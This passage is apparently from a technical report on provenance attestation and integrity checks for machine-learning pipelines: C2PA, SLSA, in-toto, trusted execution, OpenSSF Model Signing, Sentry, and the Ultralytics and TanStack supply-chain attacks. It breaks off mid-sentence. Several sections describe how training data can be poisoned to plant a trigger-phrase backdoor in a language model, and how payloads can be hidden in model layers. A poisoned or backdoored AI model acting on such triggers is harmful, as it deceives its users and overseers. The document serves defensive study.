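# Provenance attestation for machine-learning pipelines with C2PA, SLSA, in-toto and trusted execution

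## What a training pipeline must prove, and the tools for proving it

Provenance attestation attaches signed, machine-readable statements to digital files so that recipients can check where a file came from and how it was made. Software companies adopted it to detect tampering in the chain of suppliers, build servers and download sites between a programmer and a user. Machine learning has the same chain with more links. A trained model's weights are long lists of numbers, and inspecting them does not reveal which data went into them, which code ran, or whose machine it ran on. A buyer, auditor or regulator who wants to know this needs a record made during the work and some reason to believe it.

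Three open standards, C2PA, SLSA and in-toto, provide formats and rules for such a record. All three began outside machine learning. Processor makers also supply trusted execution environments, which let a remote party check what software a machine has loaded.

### A small pipeline

Suppose a company that sells accounting software wants a language model to answer customers' questions about invoices. It buys 50,000 questions and answers from a data supplier and runs a script that removes duplicates and names. It downloads a general-purpose base model from a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models. It then fine-tunes the model, or trains it a little further, on the cleaned data, using a machine rented from a cloud operator. The company evaluates the new weights on test questions it kept out of the training data, writes up the score, and publishes the weights on the hub for its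 customers.

Each file in this example is an artifact: the raw and cleaned datasets, the two scripts, the base and fine-tuned weights, the test set and the evaluation report. The invoice model's provenance is the record that connects them.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), a position paper without measurements, lists what a producer could state about a training run: the datasets with their versions and sampling policies, the scripts, the software libraries, the training settings and random seeds, the type of accelerator chip, the start and end times, and a checksum of the logs. For the release, it adds the file format, whether the model comes with its own code, malware scan results, an evaluation summary, and the permissions the model needs to run.

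### What could go wrong, and by whose hand

A data supplier can poison the training data or misstate where it came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes data poisoning, in which an attacker adds malicious examples to a training set or modifies existing ones so that the model errs, either in general or in one chosen case. For the invoice model, rows that pair a rare phrase with a particular bank account could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by that phrase. Once the company has the data, anyone with access to the machine that runs the cleaning script can change its output. The C2PA guidance also names less obvious targets: the annotations, the division into training and test sets, and the order in which examples reach the model. A record of the dataset's contents alone would miss an attack on the order, which is one reason to record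 the random seed too.

At the fine-tuning stage, the hub or the cloud operator can compromise the model. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) points out that a hub can supply a model with another model's signature. If the base model comes in an unsafe file format, it can run hidden code when someone loads it. The cloud operator can poison the data, or save money by doing less work than the company paid for. For example, making one pass over the data instead of three leaves no obvious mark on the weights.

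Google's *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021) gives examples of comparable attacks on ordinary software, one for each link in the supply chain. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruder broke into the build platform, the system that turns source code into a finished program, and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. In the attack on Webmin, a server administration tool, the attacker made the build infrastructure use source files that did not match the official ones. An attacker could do the same to a training pipeline by putting a doctored copy of the training script on the rented machine.

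Evaluation is easy to falsify, and at this stage the company itself has the strongest motive. It can test one set of weights and release another, or let test questions leak into the training data. After release, the threat again comes from the hub and from anyone with a stolen password. Google cites the attack on Codecov, a maker of software testing tools, in which an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage area from which users downloaded directly. A tampered model may be hard to notice in use. The C2PA guidance mentions attacks that insert a payload into unimportant layers of a network, or add fake layers, and barely change its accuracy. Repeating the company's evaluation would not expose these attacks.

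The sources disagree about whether to treat the producer as an adversary. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* defines integrity as protection against tampering or unauthorized modification, and SLSA's source rules use the producer's intent to distinguish authorized changes from unauthorized ones. A producer who means harm therefore falls outside the scheme. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, says that its controls cannot directly mitigate this case and points consumers to other grounds for trust, such as an active community of users reading open code, or a company's legal and reputational incentives. Spoczynski and colleagues list the producer as an adversary, along with the cloud operator and the hub. Producers may declare their inputs inaccurately to get around a regulation, and they may collude with the others. SLSA's position is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers,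 but a scheme that takes the producer's word is little help to a regulator who wants to know whether the company trained on data it had no right to use, because the producer is then the main suspect.

Every design requires trusting someone. Spoczynski and colleagues trust the operator of the public log of records, the verifiers who check them, and the users of the model.

### Digests, signatures, attestations and logs

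A digest is the short output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common one, yields 32 bytes whether the input is a ten-line script or a hundred gigabytes of weights. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, a property called collision resistance. If a customer computes the digest of the downloaded invoice model and it matches the one the company published, the customer has the same bytes the company hashed. Changing one comma in the dataset, or saving identical weights in another file format, produces an unrelated digest, so comparing digests doesn't show whether a difference matters. A digest also doesn't identify who made the file.

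A digital signature connects a digest to a person or organisation. The signer computes the signature from the digest and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key. A certificate, itself a signed document, links the public key to a name. Anyone who steals the private key can produce valid signatures under that name.

A signature on a bare digest shows only that someone endorsed the file. An attestation is a signed statement about the file. For the invoice model, it might state that the weights with digest A came from a run of the training script with digest B on the dataset with digest C, starting from base weights with digest D. A separate attestation for the cleaning step lists digest C as its output and the digest of the raw data as its input, so a verifier can trace the released weights back to what the supplier delivered.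 The attestations use digests instead of file names because names and version tags can later point to something else. Tan and colleagues argue that a digest binds the statement to the exact bytes that a customer has pulled from the hub. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses "attestation" more loosely, applying it to assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

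Signatures do not stop a company from issuing two contradictory attestations and showing each to a different customer, or from quietly withdrawing an embarrassing one. A transparency log makes both harder. It is a public record to which the operator can only append, and it usually takes the form of a Merkle tree. The operator computes the digest of every entry, then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair,

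parent = H(left child ‖ right child),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. Repeating this leaves a single digest at the top, the root, which depends on every entry below it. To prove that an attestation is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring digest at each level, about log₂ *n* of them for *n* entries. For a million entries that is 20 digests, or 640 bytes. Anyone who has kept an old root can demand a similar proof that the current tree extends the old one, and an operator who has rewritten an entry cannot produce it. A false attestation is as permanent in the log as a true one, but its author can no longer deny having made it.

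### Trusted execution and remote attestation

During fine-tuning, the invoice model is in the memory of a cloud operator's machine. The operator's administrators can ordinarily read or change that memory, and so change what the training program reports about itself. A trusted execution environment (TEE) blocks this access. The processor isolates part of the machine, encrypts data before storing them in memory, and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. According to RAND, the protection holds even if an attacker controls the operating system underneath. In a confidential VM, the protected part is a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so existing training code can run inside without much rewriting. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both work this way.

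Isolation is of little use to the company unless the company can tell a real TEE from an imitation. It can check this through remote attestation, which works roughly as follows.

1. As the confidential VM starts, the hardware computes a digest of the initial software and stores it where the operator cannot overwrite it. That software can then add digests of whatever it loads next, such as the training script.
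2. The verifier, here the company, sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.
3. The processor returns a hardware quote. It contains the stored digests, the random number and often the digest of a public key that the VM has just generated, all under a signature from a key rooted in the processor.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the processor maker's certificates and compares the digests with the values it expected. Spoczynski and colleagues call these known good values "golden values".

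If everything matches, the company knows that this particular software has started on a genuine processor of that type. The company can then send the VM the key that decrypts the dataset and accept attestations that the VM signs with its new key.

The comparison is meaningful only if the verifier knows what software the expected values represent. Somebody has to read the training software, build it in exactly the same way and compute its digests. A quote covers the software that the machine loaded, but not necessarily the data that the software read afterwards. Running the same training script on a poisoned dataset gives the same software digests, so the substitution is detectable only if the script also computes the dataset's digest and adds it to the record. The procedure also assumes sound hardware. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the processor has no known vulnerabilities, and they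 exclude physical attacks and side channels, which infer secrets from traces such as timing. These are considerable assumptions when the party under suspicion owns the building that houses the machine and so has physical access to it.

### Three standards and the questions they answer

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) was formed in 2021 in response to concerns about media origins and misinformation, according to TechTarget's *What is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA)?* C2PA lists Adobe, Arm, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic as founders. Its specification, first released in December 2021, defines the manifest, a signed bundle of statements about one asset, such as a photograph. The coalition's later guidance extends the manifest to datasets and models.

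Google introduced SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) in June 2021, modelling it on an internal system that it had used for more than eight years and required for all its production workloads. SLSA sets graded requirements for how a build service, or builder, produces and signs provenance. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, adds a track for writing and reviewing source code (SLSA, 2025).

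The oldest of the three, in-toto, began in 2015 in the Secure Systems Laboratory at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering (DeLong, 2022, *in-toto moves to the CNCF Incubator*). It records each step in making a piece of software, so that a verifier can check that authorized parties carried out the steps in the correct order. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts in-toto, dates version 1.0 to June 2023 and gave the project its highest maturity status in April 2025 (CNCF, 2025).

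The standards serve different purposes, but they overlap, and a pipeline can use them together. For example, an in-toto attestation can carry SLSA provenance as its predicate, the part that holds the claim.

| Tool | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Are these the same bytes? | Who made the file, and how |
| Digital signature | Which key signed these bytes? | Whether a thief used the key |
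| C2PA manifest | Which ingredients does the signer name for this file, and has anyone altered file or manifest since? | Whether the signer named the right ingredients, and all of them |
| SLSA build provenance | Which builder made this file, from which source and with which parameters? | Whether the source is harmless and the builder deserves trust |
| in-toto | Which steps happened, in which order, and who performed them? | Whether a step did what its name suggests |
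| Transparency log | Do all customers see the same attestations, with none removed or rewritten? | Whether the entries are true |
| TEE with hardware quote | Which software did the machine load, and on what kind of processor? | Whether that software is any good, which data it read later, and whether someone attacked the hardware |

### Authentic, true and safe

If every check on the invoice model succeeds, the customer knows that the record is authentic, meaning that the named signer made it and nobody has altered it since. C2PA uses "authentic" in this narrow sense, for facts that a verifier can show cryptographically to be free of tampering. Its guiding principles say that the specifications should not judge whether provenance data are "good" or "bad".

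A valid signature does not prove that the record is true. The company could fine-tune on its customers' private emails and then sign a statement that names the purchased dataset, and the signature would still verify. Under SLSA, provenance is a claim that a verifier must compare with expectations formed beforehand. For example, a build process can report an output digest for a file that it never really made. SLSA does not count this as a problem, because any build could have "produced" the file by copying it from input to output. The verifier catches the fraud by noticing that the source is not the expected one. Similarly, a training script could fetch finished weights from elsewhere and save them under a new name. The provenance would correctly state that the script output these weights, and only a person who read the script would learn that no training took place.

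An accurate record does not make a model safe. If the supplier poisoned the rows before the company first computed their digest, the backdoor can pass through the pipeline even though every later attestation is accurate. Tan and colleagues say that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors. The C2PA guidance says, less carefully, that a model trained with C2PA-protected data and software can make "secure predictions", but the protection covers only changes made after signing. Once someone finds the backdoor, an investigator can follow the chain of digests to the dataset and to the other models trained on it.

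### Measuring the cost

Hashing, signing and memory encryption all take time. The usual measure is overhead,

overhead = (time with the mechanism − time without it) / time without it.

If fine-tuning takes 100 minutes without a TEE and 125 minutes with one, the overhead is 25/100 = 25%. Dividing by the longer time instead would give 25/125 = 20%.

Reporting lost throughput, the drop in examples or words processed per second, gives a smaller figure than reporting overhead, the added running time, because a 20% loss of speed means 25% more time. A throughput loss *l* corresponds to an overhead of *l*/(1 − *l*), so the two figures are close for small losses and differ widely for large ones. A job that runs at half speed has lost 50% of its throughput and has an overhead of 100%.

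The choice of baseline can matter as much as the denominator. Suppose the job takes 100 minutes on bare hardware, 105 in an ordinary virtual machine (VM) and 110 in a confidential VM. The confidential VM's overhead is 10% relative to bare hardware but only 4.8% relative to the ordinary VM, and a company that already rents VMs would care about the 4.8%.

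## Signing and hashing large models with OpenSSF Model Signing and Sentry

The simplest guarantee in the invoice pipeline is that customers run the exact bytes the company signed. If the hub swapped the weights, or a thief did so with the company's hub password but not its signing key, the signature check would fail. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, provides this guarantee for models of any type and size. In April 2025, Google announced version 1.0 of the library that implements OMS (Google, 2025).

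### One signature for a folder of files

A published model is usually a folder containing the weights (often split over several files), a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. If the producer signs each file separately, a customer can end up with validly signed files that do not belong together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes. Signing the folder as a single block prevents this, but then anyone who needs one file must download and hash them all. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) instead puts one signature on a list of the files' digests, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

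1. The library computes a digest of every file in the folder, using SHA-256 unless the producer chooses another function. It skips files that belong to the version-control system Git, and the producer can exclude others.
2. It writes each file's path and digest into a list. OMS calls this list a manifest, but it is much plainer than a C2PA manifest.
3. It places the list in an in-toto statement, signs the statement, and wraps statement and signature together in a small container called a DSSE envelope.
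4. It adds what a verifier will need, such as a public key or a chain of certificates, and saves everything as a Sigstore bundle. Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software. The bundle is a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
5. The customer's copy of the library checks the signature, recomputes the digests of the downloaded files and compares each one with the list. A single mismatch makes verification fail.

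Red Hat demonstrates this with a small IBM model, Granite 3.2 2B. Verification succeeds on the intact folder and fails after someone deletes the configuration file.

In step 4, the producer can sign with a bare key, a certificate, or Sigstore's "keyless" method, which still uses a key but spares the producer from storing it. The producer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, Rekor. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log stops a rogue insider from quietly releasing models in the company's name. Google recommends the method as the default because the log prevents an attacker from giving different users different models, though the log only makes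 the second signature visible and somebody still has to watch for it.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry group's guidance, recommends OMS and distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim gives information such as a test score. OMS signatures currently provide the integrity claim. For any of these claims, the customer must first decide whether to trust the signer. The coalition advises producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model after training and before publication. Customers should verify the model after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it.

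### Who signs models

NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One signed model in the catalog, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, is 131 GB. NVIDIA signs each model after training, optimization and packaging, just before publication, so the signature gives no protection against the insider the coalition worries about.

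NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells customers to download the model, the signature and the certificate from NGC. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace all three, so a careful customer would keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier download or get it from another source.

IBM signs its Granite models, and its *Granite trust, safety and security* gives separate instructions for older and newer versions. Version 4.2 and earlier have keyless signatures under an IBM account, while version 5.0 and later use a certificate that traces back to DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. IBM lists three certificate fingerprints that customers must see during verification, which matter because DigiCert also issues certificates to other organisations. IBM still calls model signing "an experimental feature".

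Red Hat explains that a bundle signed with a certificate contains only the certificate chain, with no log entry. NVIDIA's signatures and IBM's newer ones therefore lack the log's protection, which is Google's reason for recommending the keyless method.

Model hubs could also sign on their users' behalf. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google built with Kaggle, a hub it owns. Authors upload models as usual, and the hub automatically signs each one under the uploader's identity. This is convenient, but it requires trusting the hub, because an intruder who took it over could sign as any user. The coalition's claim that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious distributor holds only when the distributor cannot use the producer's identity or key.

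### When hashing takes the time

Signing a digest takes milliseconds however large the model is. Computing the digest takes time proportional to the model's size, and Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, part of the library's documentation, expects it to be the slowest component. SHA-256 reads data in 64-byte blocks and combines each block with the result from the one before,

stateᵢ = f(stateᵢ₋₁, blockᵢ),

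so it cannot start on a block until it has finished the previous one. A single file therefore keeps one processor core busy while the others wait.

Published hashing rates differ widely. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, to hash GPT2-XL, an older language model that occupied 8,623 MB in the tests. The slowest rate was therefore 0.33 GB per second. Saving the same model to disk took 34 seconds.

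*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each with SHA-256 would take 50 to 100 hours, which works out to 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. An older benchmark in Sigstore's *model transparency* lists 2.1 seconds for signing the 14 GB model falcon-7b, or 6.7 GB per second. That speed is probably due to parallel hashing, since Sigstore's 2024 benchmark notes describe splitting files into pieces, called shards, and hashing them at the same time.

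| Hashing rate on a CPU | Where it comes from | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 GB/s | Gan and Ghodsi, slowest hash function | 5 minutes |
| 1.4–2.8 GB/s | Spoczynski and Melara, estimate for SHA-256 | 36–72 seconds |
| 6.7 GB/s | Sigstore, whole signing process | 15 seconds |

Spoczynski and Melara also write that hashing 100 GB with SHA-256 can take "several minutes", which is inconsistent with their estimate for the 10,000 models.

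A real 100 GB model would rarely be a single file. Red Hat notes that Hugging Face, the largest model hub, recommends files of around 20 GB. The OMS library can hash five such files in parallel, which would take 7 to 14 seconds at Spoczynski and Melara's rates if the disk could supply the data that fast. It can also split files into 1 GB shards, which makes the list of hashes longer, or use BLAKE3, a hash function designed to run in parallel.

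This overhead is small for a producer who signs once after days of training, or a customer who verifies once after a long download. It adds up for an operator who loads dozens of models a day and wants to check each one every time. Some systems also bypass the CPU's memory, for example by using NVIDIA's GPUDirect technology to copy weights straight from storage to the GPU, and checking them on the CPU would mean routing them through its memory first. Even without GPUDirect, an attacker could alter the weights after they are checked in CPU memory and before the GPU uses them.

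### Hashes that split the work

A GPU runs thousands of small computations at once, so it needs a hash that can be split into independent pieces, such as the Merkle tree used in transparency logs. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry system splits the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and gives each GPU thread one block to hash. Further threads then hash the digests in pairs until a single root remains. A 100 GB model has about 12 million blocks and 24 levels of pairing, and the hashes within each level can be computed independently. The root differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same data, so signer and verifier must agree on the tree structure and block size.

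The lattice hash replaces pairing with addition. For blocks M₁ to Mₖ,

LtHash = Σ h(i ‖ Mᵢ) mod q,

where h is an ordinary hash function and i is the block's position. Sentry treats each 64-byte digest as 32 separate numbers of 16 bits and adds them column by column, discarding any carry, so q is 2¹⁶ or 65,536. As a toy example, take digests of two numbers each and q = 16. Blocks with digests (9, 14) and (12, 5) then add up to (5, 3).

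The order of addition doesn't affect the sum, so each thread can add its result as soon as it finishes. Each block's hash includes its position i because otherwise an attacker could swap two blocks of weights and leave the total unchanged. To replace a block, the producer only has to subtract its old digest and add the new one.

Addition also gives attackers more options, because they can search for any combination of altered blocks whose digests add up to the original total. Gan and Ghodsi do not estimate how well a 64-byte sum resists such a search.

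### Sentry on the GPU

Sentry hashes a model after it has reached GPU memory. PyTorch scatters the model's layers across that memory, so Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of hashing them. Copying the layers into one continuous buffer first doubles the memory the model needs. Hashing each layer separately is usually slowest, but it produces a digest per layer, which would let an auditor confirm that fine-tuning changed only certain layers. Hashing the layers in place is usually fastest. This method gives each thread a table showing where its block of data is, and uses only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. Sentry then signs on the GPU too, which takes 8.94 milliseconds for a single digest and requires copying the private key into GPU memory.

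Sentry's digests cover the weights as stored in GPU memory, whereas OMS digests cover files on disk, so a producer would have to sign again for Sentry. Customers would still need to check the tokenizer and configuration file separately.

For training data, Sentry hashes each example as it arrives and adds the digest to a running total for the supplier it came from. Shuffling the data during training does not affect the total, because a sum is the same in any order. After the last batch, Sentry checks each total against the supplier's signature. By then the model has trained on any tampered example, so the company would have to discard the run or return to an earlier checkpoint. The total also cannot show whether someone changed the order of the examples, which the C2PA guidance lists among an attacker's possible targets.

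Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with sequential Sigstore-style hashing on a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX CPU. Their largest speedup for a model was 269 times, for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, which the OMS library does not offer. With SHA-256, the OMS default, Sentry was 1.1 to 30 times faster than the CPU, depending on the model and the method. The gain is smaller because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, hashing GPT2-XL with SHA-256 was 52.4 times faster than on the CPU.

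If that last factor held for a 100 GB model, the 36 to 72 seconds in the table would fall to about one second, but nobody has shown that it does. The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, and a 100 GB model would not fit in the A6000's 48 GB of memory. The speedup would also have been smaller if the baseline had hashed shards on many of the Threadripper's cores.

For datasets, the speedup of up to 180 times applies only to the authentication step. The whole data pipeline, which also loads and prepares the examples, ran up to 27 times faster on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and up to 10 times faster on HellaSwag, a set of short texts. Part of that gain comes from moving the preparation to the GPU.

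Gan and Ghodsi show absolute hashing times only in charts and do not report the time added per training step. For batches of 32 examples, they report the share of the pipeline's running time spent on authentication. If authentication does not overlap with other work, a share *s* corresponds to an overhead of *s*/(1 − *s*) over the same pipeline without it.

| Dataset | Hashing on | Share of pipeline time | Overhead |
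|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CPU | 41% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | GPU (Sentry) | 13% | 15% |
| HellaSwag | CPU | 76% | 317% |
| HellaSwag | GPU (Sentry) | 5% | 5% |

These times exclude the training computation, so the overhead on a complete run should be lower. Authentication took only 15% longer when the data came from 128 suppliers instead of one. The tests are weaker evidence about the direct path from storage to GPU that motivates the design, because Gan and Ghodsi ran GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that still sends data through the CPU's memory.

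### Intel's design and the hardware it awaits

Spoczynski and Melara, who also worked on Atlas, published their design for Intel Labs in October 2025. It runs SHA-256 and SHA-384 on Intel GPUs. They say that hashing on the GPU, faster verification and a connection to PyTorch work on current hardware. Hardware proof that the GPU did the checking, and protection of the check against tampering, must wait for TDX Connect, an extension of Intel TDX that would extend a confidential VM's protection to the GPU.

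Spoczynski and Melara publish no timings to support their speed claims. They write that the time to verify a 100 GB model drops from minutes to seconds, and elsewhere that hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean under a tenth of a second for the same model. Their sample code for PyTorch also reads the model file once to hash it and again to load it. An attacker who swapped the file between the two reads would escape detection, and the design is meant partly to close this kind of gap.

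### Finding what changed

When verification fails, the OMS list can be used to identify which file or shard changed, and Sentry's per-layer digests to identify which layer. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) describes a finer-grained method for tables, in which each leaf of a Merkle tree covers one cell, along with its column name and row number. For models in the safetensors format, each leaf covers one tensor (an array of weights), along with its name, number type and shape.

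The owner records the root on a public blockchain. A recipient whose root does not match can rebuild the tree from an authentic copy and compare it with their own, branch by branch, to find the differences. Without an authentic copy, the recipient learns only that something differs. Anyone who has an authentic copy could use it instead, so the method is mainly for investigations after the fact. If the invoice company had already trained on a tampered dataset, for example, it would be important to know how many answers the attacker had changed.

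In tests on synthetic datasets and models, the method located every changed cell and tensor. Building the tree took 3.3 to 5.7 times as long as building an ordinary Merkle tree for models, and 4.1 to 29.7 times as long for tables, rising with the number of columns. All the files were under 2 MB. A table of 800 rows and 10 columns took 995 milliseconds, or about 8,000 cells a second, so the invoice company's 50,000 questions and answers would take about 12 seconds. Inserting or deleting a row changes the row number of every later row, so most of them then count as changed.

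Ali and Cassioli concede that a signed flat list of digests, one per tensor or column, would locate single changes equally well. Such a list would also make the authentic copy unnecessary. OMS already has a signed list, and Sigstore's documentation mentions digests for individual tensors as a possible addition, so extending OMS looks like the simpler option for models.

### What the signature does not cover

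The guarantee begins at the moment of signing, and faster or finer hashing does not extend it. OMS uses in-toto's attestation format but records little more than file paths and digests, so the result is close to what SLSA's *Software attestations* calls raw signing. Maruseac and colleagues want to add training data sources and the hardware used, and are working on this with the Coalition for Secure AI.

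NVIDIA also uses OMS to sign agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* warns that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe", and the same is true of models. If an intruder replaces the invoice company's training script before the run, the company will unknowingly sign the backdoored weights, and every customer's verification will succeed.

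## SLSA build provenance, tested by the Ultralytics attack

A customer could catch the swapped training script by comparing a trustworthy record of what ran with what should have run. In SLSA build provenance, the builder (the service that runs the job) writes and signs that record. Attackers have published malicious software with valid provenance, which gives evidence of where the method fails.

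### The build levels

A signed record is only as trustworthy as the builder that produced it, so SLSA grades builders. The Build track in the current version, 1.2, has four levels, starting with L0, which has no requirements.

| Level | What the builder must do | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Produce provenance, signed or unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source |
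| L2 | Run the job on a hosted service that generates and signs the provenance itself | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | Also keep jobs from influencing one another, and keep the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

Anyone can forge L1 provenance. Forging it at L2 takes a deliberate attack, which may still be easy, so L2 mainly deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. At L3, the forger must exploit a vulnerability that SLSA considers most adversaries unable to exploit. The producer's job is to choose a suitable builder, build the same way each time so that others know what to expect, and distribute the provenance.

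Most of the difference between L2 and L3 is isolation. SLSA requires an L3 builder to guarantee that:

- no job can read the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance;
- jobs running at the same time cannot affect one another;
- each job starts in a fresh environment, with nothing left over from earlier jobs;
- no job can plant false entries in a cache that another job uses (a cache stores intermediate files so that later jobs can skip some work);
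- nobody can influence a job remotely unless the provenance records it.

The rules apply even between two jobs from the same customer, but they protect only a well-intentioned job. A producer whose script downloads and runs a stranger's code can still receive L3 provenance.

### Provenance for the invoice model

In 2023, Google proposed treating training as a build and training data as a dependency, one of the files that a build uses. The cloud operator's training service would then be the builder of the invoice model, and the model's provenance would be the predicate of an in-toto attestation. The table gives values for the main SLSA fields, using the digests from the opening example.

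| Field | Content for the invoice model | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Fine-tuned weights, digest A | The job itself may report the digest |
| `builder.id` | The cloud operator's training service | The verifier accepts only certain keys for each builder |
| `buildType` | Link to a description of the service and its parameters | Must match the verifier's expectation |
| `externalParameters` | Repository and branch with the training script; names of the dataset and base model | Complete at L3; the verifier must check them |
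| `resolvedDependencies` | Exact version of the repository; script, digest B; dataset, digest C; base weights, digest D; software libraries | Best effort, even at L3 |

The last three fields belong to `buildDefinition`, which describes the inputs, while `builder.id` belongs to `runDetails`, which describes the builder and the particular run. Settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data could also be external parameters, but SLSA recommends moving them into a file in the repository so that checking the repository's version covers them too.

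SLSA's weakest rule applies to a model's most important ingredient, its dataset. The dataset's name is an external parameter, but its digest belongs among the resolved dependencies, and SLSA lets a builder omit entries from that list at every level. At L2, the company's own job may even supply the list. A model could therefore have L3 provenance that does not identify the exact data used to train it. Customers who want to refuse provenance without a dataset digest have to add that condition themselves.

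To verify the model, a customer's software would go through these steps:

1. It checks the signature and looks up the signing key and `builder.id` together in the customer's list of trusted builders. The list sets the highest level the customer accepts from each builder, which may be lower than the builder claims.
2. It checks that the digest in `subject` matches the downloaded weights.
3. It compares the builder, the build type, the source repository and the external parameters with expected values, and rejects any parameter it does not recognise.
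4. If the customer wishes, it repeats the process for the dependencies, such as the cleaned dataset and the base weights.

The expected values can come from the producer or the source repository. The customer can also accept the first release as it is and raise an alert if a later one differs.

An L3 builder that fetched the script from the repository into a fresh environment would defeat an intruder who planted a doctored copy on the rented machine. The intruder would have to change the repository instead, which SLSA's source track addresses. L3 does not cover a malicious insider at the build platform, so the cloud operator, who signs the provenance, could still make one pass over the data instead of three.

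### The Ultralytics attack

Ultralytics publishes a widely used Python library for computer vision on the Python Package Index (PyPI). In December 2024 an attacker uploaded four malicious versions of it. The publication times below come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), and PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how the attacker got each of the two pairs of releases onto PyPI.

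| Version | Published (UTC) | Route | Valid attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | The project's own release workflow | Yes |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | The project's own release workflow | Yes |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | Upload with a stolen token | None |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December | Upload with a stolen token | None |

Version 8.3.41 stayed online for about 12 hours, and 8.3.42 for one.

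The project built its releases with GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts, called workflows, in response to events in a code repository. Outsiders could trigger one workflow that ran with the project's privileges and inserted text from outside into a script, where it could run as commands. The attacker used this weakness to poison a cache, and the release workflow then built from that cache and published the result. According to Socket, William Woodruff of the security firm Trail of Bits pointed out that such weaknesses had been publicly known since at least 2021 and that the project had had the same kind of weakness earlier in the year.

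The attestations for 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 were accurate. PyPI's publish attestations cover less than SLSA provenance does. They tie a package to the repository and workflow that published it, and the project's workflow had published both of these packages.

Ultralytics chief executive Glenn Jocher, however, wrote in the project's security advisory, quoted by Socket, that the attack appeared to have "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff replied that the workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them. Trail of Bits helped build PyPI's attestation system, so Woodruff had a stake in the argument, but the signed records support his account. Jocher's wording fits versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 a little better, because the attacker avoided attestation for those by using an upload token, which PyPI still allowed.

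Sigstore's public log and the attestations showed investigators that 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had come through the workflow, so PyPI's staff could rule out a stolen upload token and concentrate on the repository and the build. The attestations also gave a signed time and the exact version of the source, which Woodruff said helped corroborate the cache-poisoning theory. The later pair of releases stood out because they had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository. PyPI suspects the token used to upload them was left over from before the project switched to short-lived credentials.

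Users benefited less, because installation tools did not yet compare attestations with expected values. This check would have blocked 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but not the other two.

The L3 rule on caches directly addresses those other two. It requires a build's output to be identical whether or not the build uses the cache, and the Ultralytics release did not meet that requirement. A builder that enforced the rule would have blocked this route, although the workflow would still have been vulnerable. The L3 rule on secrets would not have protected the upload token, which belonged to the project rather than the platform.

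The invoice pipeline could have the same weakness. Fine-tuning jobs often store a tokenized copy of the dataset so that later runs don't have to tokenize it again. An attacker could alter that copy without changing the original dataset or the training script, and the provenance could still list the correct digests for both.

### TanStack, and valid provenance on 84 malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, a similar attack succeeded on a larger scale against TanStack, a family of libraries on npm, the main JavaScript registry. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). These versions carried valid SLSA provenance.

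SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how the attacker got it:

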